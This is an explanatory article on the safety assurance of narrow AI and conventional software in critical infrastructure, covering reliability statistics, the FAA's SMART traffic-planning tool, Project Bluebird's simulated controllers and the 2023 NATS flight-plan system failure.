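# Safety risks of narrow AI in air traffic control, vehicle engine management and other critical infrastructure

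## What narrow AI does in infrastructure and how safety is measured

Narrow AI is software that can perform only one bounded task, such as predicting air traffic or setting how much fuel an engine receives. It helps run airspace, road vehicles, chemical plants and power grids. The definition covers software that learns its behaviour from data, and also a good deal of older software that engineers wrote line by line and never called AI.

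General-purpose models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, differ from narrow AI in that they accept almost any request put into words. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy*, an article for the aviation news site AVweb, that the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, made this distinction for air traffic control on 15 September 2026. Duffy said the tools under consideration differ from the advanced general-purpose models behind wider safety worries. He said the tools would give controllers information, for instance about routes around bad weather, and would be introduced gradually, in "a slow roll into the airspace".

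That reassurance combines two independent claims, one about what the software can do and one about who makes the decision. An airline could use a general-purpose model only for advice, while the narrow program that keeps a car engine idling acts many times a second without human involvement. A narrow task also doesn't limit the harm, since the task may be moving an airliner's control surfaces.

### A control loop, and three kinds of controller

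A control loop is the repeated cycle of measuring, deciding, acting and measuring the result. For example, a petrol engine might have a target idling speed of 800 revolutions per minute. A sensor beside a toothed wheel on the crankshaft produces a pulse as each tooth passes, and the engine's control unit works out the speed from the time between pulses. When the driver switches on the air conditioning, the compressor draws power from the engine and the speed drops to, say, 740. The control unit subtracts 740 from 800 and responds to the error of 60 by opening the throttle a little and firing the spark plugs slightly earlier. The new spark timing takes effect at the next combustion, within about 40 milliseconds in a four-cylinder engine. The extra air takes longer to have an effect because it first has to fill the intake pipes. The next measurements might be 770 and then 790, and the correction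 shrinks as the error does.

The main difficulty is choosing the size of the correction. The engine stalls if the correction is too small, but if it is too large, the control unit keeps opening the throttle when enough air is already on its way, and the speed overshoots. The next correction then overshoots in the other direction, and the engine surges up and down. This happens because the controller is poorly matched to the engine, even though no part has broken, the sensor is accurate and the arithmetic is right.

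Engineers can write the logic for the deciding step by hand. For idle speed, they might use a formula that multiplies the current error by one constant and the error accumulated over the last few seconds by another. Anyone with the formula can work out the output for any input.

Instead of written rules, they can also fill it with a learned component, a part whose behaviour a computer fitted to data or found by trial and error. An example would be a small neural network, a long chain of weighted sums whose weights were fitted to recordings from many engines. If the weights no longer change once the maker releases the product, the network is a frozen model. Every car then carries the same network, and the same input always gives the same output. Engineers can test it as much as time allows, but it contains no written rules for them to read and check.

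A model that keeps learning in use adjusts its weights in the car, perhaps to account for engine wear. That could make it a better controller than either alternative, but it also means that after a month each car has a slightly different controller, and none has the one that the maker tested. Many hand-written engine controllers also adapt in a limited way, for example by storing a small correction for a dirty throttle, but a written rule fixes how that correction changes and how far it can go.

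### Advising, acting within limits, acting alone

How much a wrong output matters depends on the checks between it and the machinery. In the most limited role, the software advises and a person decides. *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description from the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, presents the agency's new tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and continuously updates its recommendations. The magazine *Flying* reported that human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Human review protects against errors only if the person has the time and information to disagree. People check a recommendation less thoroughly than their formal role implies when it arrives seconds before a deadline or comes from a tool with a long record of being right.

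In the intermediate role, the software acts directly, but an independent monitor enforces limits on what it does. The monitor is a simpler, separate mechanism that checks the controller and can override it or shut it down. In the idling car, a second chip with its own program could compare the throttle opening with the position of the accelerator pedal, and cut the fuel if the throttle is wide open while nobody is pressing the pedal. The main controller can then be as complex as its makers want. It can still waste fuel or stall the engine, but it can cause a dangerous surge only if the monitor also fails.

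Software that acts alone has no person or monitor to catch its errors, so safety depends entirely on the controller. Any of the three kinds of controller can fill any of the three roles. A frozen model that advises and a continuously learning model that acts alone are both narrow AI, but they require very different amounts of safety evidence.

### Hazards, rates and targets

Safety engineers start from hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as an engine speeding up by itself while the car is in gear and somebody is crossing in front of it. Severity grades the worst harm that could reasonably result, from a minor injury to many deaths. The failure rate is the number of failures per hour of operation, and regulators and standards tolerate lower rates for more severe hazards. For example, a surge into a pedestrian crossing has to be far rarer than a stall at the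 lights, which drivers will tolerate occasionally.

These judgements lead to an integrity level, a grade that sets how rigorous development must be, based on the harm a failure could do. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. For functions that operate continuously, SIL 4, the highest level, corresponds to between one dangerous failure per billion hours and one per hundred million hours. Aviation and the car industry have their own grades.

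For civil aircraft, the best-known target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, where catastrophic means, roughly, the loss of the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. They did not think the requirement unreasonable, because an airliner has many critical systems. They also noted that the figure, as then stated, excluded software faults.

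A failure rate per hour does not suit every system. An emergency shutdown system for a reactor does nothing for years and then has to work once, so engineers state its target as a probability of failure on demand. Total time out of service is a possible measure for an air traffic system, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a few long outages are probably less dangerous than many short ones, and that some kinds of wrong output may be worse than either.

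### What failure-free hours can show

Suppose engineers run a controller for n hours in realistic conditions and it never fails. How low a failure rate have they shown?

In 1993 Butler and Finelli set out a model of software failure in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software fails when an input triggers a design fault that was there from the start, not because it wears out. If each input has a small constant probability p of triggering a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, the probability of running for n hours without failure is (1 − p)^(Kn). For small p this is almost exactly e^(−λn), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour.

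The bound follows in two lines. Find the rate at which n clean hours would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would run this long without a failure. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95% upper bound. A bound of 10⁻⁹ per hour requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. The table applies the same calculation to the upper limit of each industrial level.

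| Target | Highest failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

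Butler and Finelli's own example is ten times stricter, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. They calculated that the expected time to the first failure in testing would be over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with ten thousand. They noted that test budgets for such systems rarely allow more than ten copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises. An observer who starts from a particular form of complete ignorance and then sees t hours without failure should give even odds that the next t hours will also be free of failure. This observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of running for another billion. To be more confident on the same evidence, the observer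 must have been more confident at the start. In one of their examples, the target was a million hours and the test lasted a thousand, so the observer had to more or less believe that the system met the target before the test began.

Both papers are about hand-written software, but the arithmetic uses only hours and failures, so it applies unchanged to a frozen neural network. Safety is harder to demonstrate for a model that keeps learning. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault of any size, and they saw no way to regain confidence except another long run without failure. Each update to a learning model is the same kind of change, made without an engineer reviewing it.

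The bound holds only for conditions like those of the test. Makers therefore state an operational domain, the conditions under which they intend the system to work. For the idle controller, it might be standard petrol, air temperatures from −30 to 45 °C and altitudes up to 3,000 metres. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a component learned from and the conditions it meets in use, and it can occur within the stated domain. Suppose the recordings all came from new engines. After 150,000 kilometres, deposits have narrowed the air passages, and a given throttle opening lets in less air than it did anywhere in the data. The car is still within its stated domain, which doesn't mention deposits. Hand-written software has a version of the same problem. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no method for predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

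### Attempts to get round the limit

Simulation can shorten testing, because a computer can run through years of driving in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli allowed for this. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Flight control systems receive ten or more inputs a second, so simulation saves them far less time unless each test also runs much faster than real time. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. But the simulator may not be trustworthy, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may itself be wrong. For a component that learned from data, I expect the main weakness to be how realistic the simulated inputs are.

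Fixing bugs improves reliability less and less as testing continues, because the faults that show up often are found first. Littlewood and Strigini report figures from testing a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Each gain in reliability took proportionally more testing than the last. Butler and Finelli extrapolated published records of six programs to their reliability target for a ten-hour flight, and found that exposing the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

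Redundancy works well for hardware because two pumps with separate power supplies seldom break in the same hour. But two computers running the same program fail together on the same bad input. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several units at once, including units meant to back each other up. Some engineers hoped to avoid it by having separate teams write separate versions of the program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs, at one run per second. The voting system would fail about once in a hundred million hours if the versions failed independently, but could fail as often as about once in a hundred hours if they did not.

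Experiments have contradicted the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, and far more versions failed together than would be expected by chance. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this can happen even if the programmers don't copy one another, because some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input makes another's more likely. Diverse versions were still more reliable than single ones, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict. The experiments did not involve machine learning, but the reasoning about hard inputs also applies there. Two networks trained on the same recordings will tend to perform poorly in situations the recordings rarely cover.

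### Design evidence and architecture

Testing therefore falls short of the strictest targets by several orders of magnitude, so assurance has to draw on how engineers designed and built the system. One source of assurance is a good development process, and Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence a process's past record justifies in its next product. If nothing is known about the process beforehand, the expected chance of another success after n successes in n projects is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give 11/12, which leaves a one-in-twelve chance that the next product misses its target.

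Integrity levels rest largely on this type of evidence, since they prescribe stricter practices for more serious hazards. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given level proves about the finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, while another states that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

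Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. An engineer might prove that the idle controller never opens the throttle beyond 15% for any speed reading from 0 to 7,000 rpm, which testing a sample of readings cannot establish. But the proof is about a description of the system, and Littlewood and Strigini stress that the description may not match the world. If the sensor reports 400 rpm when the engine is turning at 800, the controller opens the throttle unnecessarily even though the proof is still valid. Proofs can also contain mistakes. And proof may be infeasible for a design that nobody planned with it in mind, which is why Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, want designers to choose an architecture that suits formal methods.

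Pairing the main controller with an independent monitor can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose the controller goes outside its limits at most once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor misses at most one such event in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, the controller needs 300,000 hours of testing without going outside its limits, which a hundred copies can supply in about four months. The monitor needs some 30,000 test events without a miss. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to miss in the situations that defeat the controller, the same assumption that failed for the 27 programs. This is why the monitor is supposed to be simple and separate, preferably with its own sensor. A monitor with only a few lines of code also has less room for hidden faults and is practical to prove correct.

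A safety case combines these pieces of evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the idling car, the top claim might be that the engine will not surge while the driver's foot is off the pedal. The case would support that claim with the proof of the throttle limit, the tests of the monitor, the hours on the road, and an argument that the two chips share no sensor or power supply. Littlewood and Strigini caution that combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but usually not dramatically.

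Strigini (2025) describes scheduled air transport as remarkably safe, but recalls that Littlewood was asking in the 1980s how Airbus could claim as fact that it had met a one-in-a-billion requirement. Decades of good results are evidence about the aircraft that flew during them. When no one can show in advance that a new system meets its target, Littlewood and Strigini saw a few honest options: deploy it with limited confidence, keep it out of service, or set a less strict requirement at first and openly defend that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

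## SMART, the US tool for planning air traffic

Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART) is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) new software for predicting congestion in US airspace. It recommends changes to routes and departure times, and people decide whether to make them. The FAA and SMART's critics disagree about how much testing such a tool needs when human controllers still keep aircraft apart.

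### The path of a recommendation

In the US, 22 en route centres manage flights between airports. Each centre divides its airspace into sectors, and a controller or a small team handles the aircraft in each one. Their first duty is to keep aircraft separated, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. SMART is a tool for other staff, who plan the flow of traffic, delaying or rerouting flights so that no sector or runway receives more aircraft than it can handle.

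Suppose thunderstorms look likely to close some airspace south of Washington at five in the afternoon. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. SMART might predict that 20 flights will try to use a neighbouring sector that can handle 15, and recommend sending five of them further west. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and forward the recommendation to the agency's Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flows nationwide. According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), the Command Center passes the recommendation to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, where local managers accept or reject it. If they accept, the five flights take the western route, and controllers there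 separate them from other traffic as usual.

The FAA has published little about how SMART makes its predictions. The FAA's fact sheet describes a cloud-based platform that uses AI but doesn't specify a model or training method, so it is unclear how much of SMART is learned and how much is conventional code. Either could produce a bad forecast, but a learned component would also be exposed to distribution shift, for example in weather that was rare in its training data.

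### From contract to national use

The FAA announced the contract on 22 June 2026 in the press release *MODERN SKIES* (2026). The supplier, Air Space Intelligence, is to provide Flow Management Data and Services, a new data system for the Command Center that includes SMART as an enhancement. Ryan puts the value of the whole contract at $875 million over 12 years. In the announcement, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the partners would "begin developing" the two platforms, while the company's chief executive described the technology as commercially proven and already in use at major airlines.

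Thirteen weeks later, on 21 September, the FAA began using SMART for flights at the three main airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to the airspace of all 22 en route centres.

Ryan reports that, by the agency's early figures, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutings, which saved an average of about 10 minutes and just under 80 gallons of fuel each. That comes to about 30 hours and 14,000 gallons over 50 days, with fewer than four flights rerouted a day. These savings are estimates, because nobody can observe how long the same flight would have taken on its original route. The average also leaves out any time lost by other flights because the rerouted ones joined their routes.

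None of these figures measures safety. To measure it, the FAA would need to report how often the forecasts were wrong, how many recommendations managers rejected and why, and whether any sector received more traffic than its controllers could comfortably handle. The sample is also small. Even if all 180 reroutings were harmless, the true rate of harmful reroutings could still be as high as one in 60, according to the 3/n rule for failure-free tests.

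### What the lawmakers asked

On 9 October, more than two dozen members of Congress asked Duffy and the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, to pause the tool. They said they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). In the full letter (Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026), they added that several sources had told them frontline staff heard about the launch only days beforehand, or not at all. They also asked why the FAA had chosen Washington for the trial, given that 67 people had died there in January 2025 when an airliner and a military helicopter collided.

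The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed and signed a safety risk assessment, and whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date. They asked how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the overrides. A White House memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and operator training. The lawmakers cited the memorandum and asked whether the department had applied that classification to SMART.

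The lawmakers asked for answers by 19 October. They understood that the FAA would evaluate SMART for 90 days before using it nationwide, and asked what would count as success. A 90-day evaluation from 21 September would have run until 20 December, but the FAA announced the national extension on day 50. Ryan and Pope both report that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training.

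The FAA defends SMART on the grounds that it is a planning layer and leaves the job of keeping aircraft separated to controllers. Bedford argued in comments to Reuters that better tools will lead to better decisions (*FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, The Jerusalem Post).

Some of the confusion comes from the word "conflict". The FAA says SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur", which seems to mean times when too many flights are due in the same place at once. Bedford spoke in June of "scheduling conflicts" that end up as delays, and the rest of the FAA's description fits that meaning. But controllers use "conflict" to mean that two aircraft are on course to come too close together, so the FAA's phrase can sound like a warning of collisions.

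The risk from a bad forecast depends partly on how far ahead SMART is looking. In June the FAA talked about dealing with delays days, weeks or even months in advance. A bad forecast for next week will be revised many times before any aircraft takes off. But SMART also updates its recommendations throughout the day, and a forecast for the next hour or two affects aircraft that are already flying or about to depart. That leaves planners less time to notice an error and controllers fewer ways to work around it.

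### How a planning error could reach the aircraft

The FAA is right that SMART cannot steer two aircraft into each other. Before a harmful recommendation could lead to a collision, it would have to get past the specialists, the Command Center and a local manager, and then a controller would have to fail to keep the aircraft apart. Airliners also carry collision-avoidance equipment as a last resort. But SMART can make the controller's job harder in at least three ways.

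The most direct risk is that a wrong forecast overloads a sector. Suppose a sector can safely take 15 aircraft at once. SMART predicts 11 and recommends adding three. A storm then moves, other flights divert around it, and the sector has 15 aircraft before the extra three arrive. The controller now has 18. That is 20% over the limit, but the number of pairs that could come into conflict has risen 46%, from 105 to 153. Most of those pairs are far apart and need no attention, but the controller still has to work out which ones do.

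The local manager can guard against this by rejecting the recommendation. If the manager accepts it, the controller can still put aircraft into holding patterns or ask neighbouring sectors to stop sending more. But a controller is more likely to miss something when overloaded, so the error that creates the danger also weakens the last human check on it. Multiplying the chance of a bad forecast by a controller's normal error rate would therefore underestimate the risk.

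People may also come to trust SMART's recommendations too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A manager might accept a poor reroute, or stop looking for congestion that the tool has not predicted. The lawmakers cited a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, and noted that the bias is worse when people are overworked, which is a concern at an agency short of controllers.

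A good record can make this worse. Suppose one recommendation in 200 is bad, and managers who check carefully catch 90% of the bad ones. One recommendation in 2,000 is then both bad and accepted. If months of good advice make the managers less careful and they catch only half, the figure rises to one in 400. Now suppose an update cuts bad recommendations to one in 1,000, but managers trust the tool so much that they catch only 20% of them. The figure is then one in 1,250, which is worse than the original tool with careful managers.

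The safeguard here is three human reviews between the software and the controller, by the specialists, the Command Center and the local manager. These may add less protection than three independent checks would, because all three reviewers may be looking at the same forecast, and each may assume that the others have checked it. A recommendation is also harder for the local manager to reject once two offices have passed it on. Records of what managers rejected, and why, would help show whether the reviews work, though a rejection rate that falls to zero could mean either that the tool has become excellent or that people have stopped checking.

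SMART could also create a common-cause failure, in which one error affects every centre at once. One problem the FAA lists is that airlines, operators and the agency often plan from different data. SMART is meant to give them one shared picture, which should prevent many misunderstandings. But planners who use different data are less likely to make the same mistake, so sharing data also removes some protection. If a faulty wind feed made every eastbound flight appear ten minutes late, all 22 centres could plan around the same wrong arrival times, and they would not find the error by comparing their data.

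Local managers are again the main barrier, since each centre makes its own decisions and can compare the forecast with its own radar and weather information. The FAA also describes SMART as working alongside its existing systems, which could provide a check on its forecasts. That check will be less independent once SMART takes its data from the new data system. Limiting the trial to the Washington area also kept any shared error within one region, but the national extension removed that barrier.

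SMART needs less rigorous assurance than software that gives instructions to pilots, because more steps come between its errors and any harm, which gives people more chances to catch them. It still affects safety, because controllers can be relied on to catch its mistakes only if they have a manageable amount of traffic, and SMART helps determine how much they have.

### How the FAA assesses changes

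The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026), published in July, sets out how the branch of the agency that provides air traffic services decides how much scrutiny a change needs. The office proposing a change first decides whether it could affect the safety of those services. If it could, the office describes the change, its purpose, and the people, equipment, procedures and operating environment involved. It then decides whether a short written justification is enough or it must convene a panel of experts and affected staff.

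A full assessment has five phases: describe the system, identify the hazards, analyse the risk, assess it and treat it. For SMART, a panel might identify the hazard of a sector receiving more traffic than its controller can manage. The cause could be an inaccurate forecast, and the conditions could be thunderstorms at a busy time with a controller off sick. The panel would work out the credible outcomes, meaning those it is reasonable to expect within about 30 years, the typical life of an air traffic control system.

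The panel then grades how severe each outcome would be, before considering how likely it is. An event is minor if there is ample time to avoid an accident, major if an accident could happen without a timely response, hazardous if the aircraft narrowly avoid a collision, and catastrophic if an accident kills at least one person. Severity and likelihood together give the level of risk. The panel can count a protection only if it is already part of the system in operation and has proved effective. Controllers' work in separating aircraft qualifies, but a newly created desk of specialists in Washington would not, because it would have no record when SMART started.

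If the risk is too high, the FAA prefers to remove it by changing the design, followed by adding safety devices, then warnings, then procedures and training. Training alone is normally not enough. The proposer also sets measurable safety targets and plans how to monitor whether the change meets them. For SMART, a design measure might stop the tool from recommending any reroute that would leave a sector within two aircraft of its limit, which would be much stronger than telling managers to be careful about busy sectors.

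The manual's examples of changes that commonly need a full panel include new systems used in air traffic control, prototypes running in live airspace, and directives that give decision support tools new functions. SMART appears to fit at least one of these descriptions, so calling it a planning tool does not exempt it, though the word "commonly" leaves the FAA some discretion. The agency has a shorter process for local changes but does not allow it for new equipment or systems. Under its own rules, the FAA would therefore ordinarily produce the signed risk assessment that the lawmakers requested.

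Extending SMART nationwide also brings in risks specific to individual facilities. The FAA acknowledges in the manual that a national assessment can struggle to cover these risks, and expects local assessments to consider them. Experience in Washington, with its three large airports and military traffic, reveals little about the risks of mountain weather around Denver or oceanic arrivals in California. The FAA also warns in the manual that unexpected safety events often occur while staff are adjusting to a new way of working, which makes the reports of very short notice more serious.

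A panel of this kind can establish that knowledgeable people looked for hazards and recorded their reasoning, and that a named official accepted the risk, but not how often a new forecasting tool will be wrong. The FAA asks panels to use historical records, tests or simulations where they can, but a new tool has little history, so panels have to rely on expert judgement where data are missing. Certifying learned components is a separate problem with its own standard. For SMART, much of the missing evidence would have to come from monitoring the tool in use, which is why it mattered how long the Washington trial ran and what it measured.

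### Software that would direct aircraft itself

Software that told pilots where to fly would need far stronger evidence. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that no such system is in operation. Existing tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but controllers decide what to do about them. Carvell and colleagues work on Project Bluebird, a British research project that tests software controllers in simulation. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace.

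The project built a digital twin, a detailed simulation of real airspace and traffic. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents the version for the London Area Control Centre. The twin is probabilistic because controllers do not know the exact wind or how quickly a particular pilot will climb, and software that performed well only with perfect information would be little use.

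Two of the project's software controllers have taken an adapted version of the exam for NATS trainees. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon plans a path for each aircraft by generating many variations, keeping the better ones and repeating the process. Neither is a neural network trained on past traffic, so their results are not direct evidence of how a learned controller would perform. The exam would work equally well for a learned controller, because it assesses only what a controller does.

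The exam comes from a five-month basic course. Developers can practise on about 30 exercises, but the three test exercises stay hidden, as they do for human students. Each lasts 30 minutes. Instructors watch and write a report, and a certified assessor then grades each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors.

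| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved after its developers changed its rules to spot conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. Neither Hawk nor Falcon let two aircraft come too close, but Hawk still failed on safety because the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

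Trainee controllers learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that remain safe even if they never speak to the aircraft again. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path. The fail-safe method is to clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and allow the rest of the climb once they have passed. If the controller instead cleared it all the way up because it was predicted to pass safely behind, a late response from the pilot or a different wind could make that prediction wrong.

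Assessing the method is useful here because testing alone would prove very little. The three exercises amount to an hour and a half of control. By the 3/n rule, a clean record over that time is compatible with as many as two losses of separation per hour. An instructor who sees six risky instructions has found a problem that the absence of incidents could not reveal.

The exam results depend on the judges and the simulator. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by software. The instructors' agreement on ranking was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), which is well above chance but far from unanimous. They were about as consistent when scoring the software as when scoring the trainees. In the three test exercises, between 92% and 100% of simulated aircraft stayed within half the separation minimum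 of their paths in the training college's simulator. The researchers checked the others by hand.

NATS's Richard Cannon gave a more optimistic account of the first round in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*. He said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up in real time, and that the underlying problem was processing power, not the agent's method. Faster computers might well improve long-range planning, but the safety comments concern a problem of technique, which is that an instruction relied on a prediction coming true.

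The latest results, from November 2026, are about whether controllers can understand the software. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon manage simulated traffic. The display marked which other aircraft each agent was taking into account and showed Falcon's planned routes. This helped the controllers find faults. For example, they noticed that Hawk was taking into account the risk of one aircraft catching up with another when their speeds differed by only 12 knots. Falcon's complete plans gave the controllers more information but were harder to follow.

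The controllers often judged that the agents did not control traffic well, and seeing the agents' reasoning did not necessarily make them trust it. One described becoming steadily more negative as an agent repeated a mistake. This is the opposite of automation bias, and the setting probably helps explain it. The controllers were experts at the task, had been asked to look for faults, and had no traffic of their own to manage. A manager handling a SMART recommendation during a busy shift may have the same expertise, but has traffic to manage and has not been asked to look for faults.

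Bluebird's next planned step was a trial on live data in 2026. According to Karp and Iannotta, data would flow one way from the NATS operations room, and an agent would give instructions only to simulated copies of the real aircraft, so it could not affect any flight. Researchers would then compare the agent's decisions with those of the controllers on duty. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that the project would first see how far it could get with a fully autonomous controller. The researchers planned to turn to more modest uses afterwards, because a fully autonomous controller "would rightly take a very long time to regulate".

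*Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes two such uses. The software could recommend instructions to a controller who manages the traffic, or it could manage the traffic while a controller supervises and steps in when necessary. A supervising controller can always intervene, but has to notice the problem, understand the traffic and take over within minutes or less. The study suggests rotating roles and giving controllers regular hands-on practice so that they can still manage traffic when the software cannot.

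## The failure of the UK flight-plan system in August 2023

On the morning of 28 August 2023, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace shut itself down, and its backup did the same within 20 seconds. The software contained no machine learning, but the case is still relevant to learned systems because the main unit and the backup ran the same program, as two copies of a frozen model would.

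### Two places called DVL

An airline that wants to cross European airspace files a flight plan with Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates air traffic across the continent. The plan describes the route as a series of waypoints, which are named positions on the map. Eurocontrol adds more waypoints and sends the plan to each country on the route. In the UK it goes to NATS, where a system called FPRSA-R extracts the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it on for display at controllers' workstations.

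The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK's aviation regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate the failure. The panel's account is in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). At 08:32, FPRSA-R received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The message contained both the airline's original route and Eurocontrol's longer list of waypoints. The software correctly found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, then looked for the point where it would leave.

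The true exit point, SITET, was on Eurocontrol's list but not in the airline's original route, an omission the rules allow. The software therefore searched for the next waypoint, ETRAT, which was also missing from the original route. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. DVL was in the original route, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass about six hours before it reached the UK.

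The software now had a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It could not extract a UK section from that route, so it raised a critical exception, an error of last resort, and disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same search and also disconnected.

More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, but duplicate names alone were not enough to cause the failure. NATS lists six conditions that had to coincide, including that the second DVL was close to the UK exit point and that the airline's route omitted the exit point itself. NATS had foreseen the problem in a design guide for the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, but the supplier's programmers missed that logic when they wrote the code.

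Testing didn't reveal the omission because the six conditions never came up together in more than 400,000 test plans. By the 3/n rule, that many clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of up to one plan in about 133,000. The system handled roughly three million plans a year, so at that rate it could have stopped 22 times a year. By August 2023 it had processed over 15 million real plans, which lowers the bound to one in five million, or one stoppage every 20 months. That bound is too low, because the supplier had rewritten much of the program in 2021 and only some of the 15 million plans went through the new version.

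### From 800 plans an hour to 60

When the automatic system stopped, controllers still had four hours of stored flight data. That data went out of date as aircraft changed speed, height or route, and staff had to type in the corrections. NATS had seven terminals for this at its Swanwick centre, because staff normally corrected only the few plans the software rejected. Capacity fell from around 800 plans an hour to about 60.

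NATS limited traffic to what staff could handle. From 11:00 it accepted 360 flights an hour, about three-quarters of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and to 30 at 13:00. These limits applied only to departures from Europe, so aircraft already crossing the Atlantic kept arriving and staff had to give them priority.

Restarting the system did not help. The message switch that feeds FPRSA-R keeps each plan at the front of its queue until FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed the plan. FPRSA-R could never confirm this one, so whenever engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the same plan and FPRSA-R stopped again. Both systems were working as designed. NATS's specialists knew each one well, but the supplier's engineers better understood how the two worked together.

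It was a public holiday, and the engineer with the authority to restart the hardware was on call at home. He helped remotely, then drove in and arrived at 11:47. NATS did not contact the supplier until 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. By 12:58 the supplier's engineers had worked out that the problem plan had to go into a separate queue. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

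### Safe in the air, costly on the ground

Controllers use flight data to anticipate where each aircraft is going. If the software had passed on a wrong route, a controller might have expected the aircraft in the wrong place. NATS (2023) explained in its preliminary report that the software stops when it cannot find a safe way to continue, so that no incorrect data reaches a controller. The traffic limits then protected controllers from having to identify unexpected aircraft while keeping others apart. NATS checked radar data and safety reports for the day and found no flight safety event caused by the failure.

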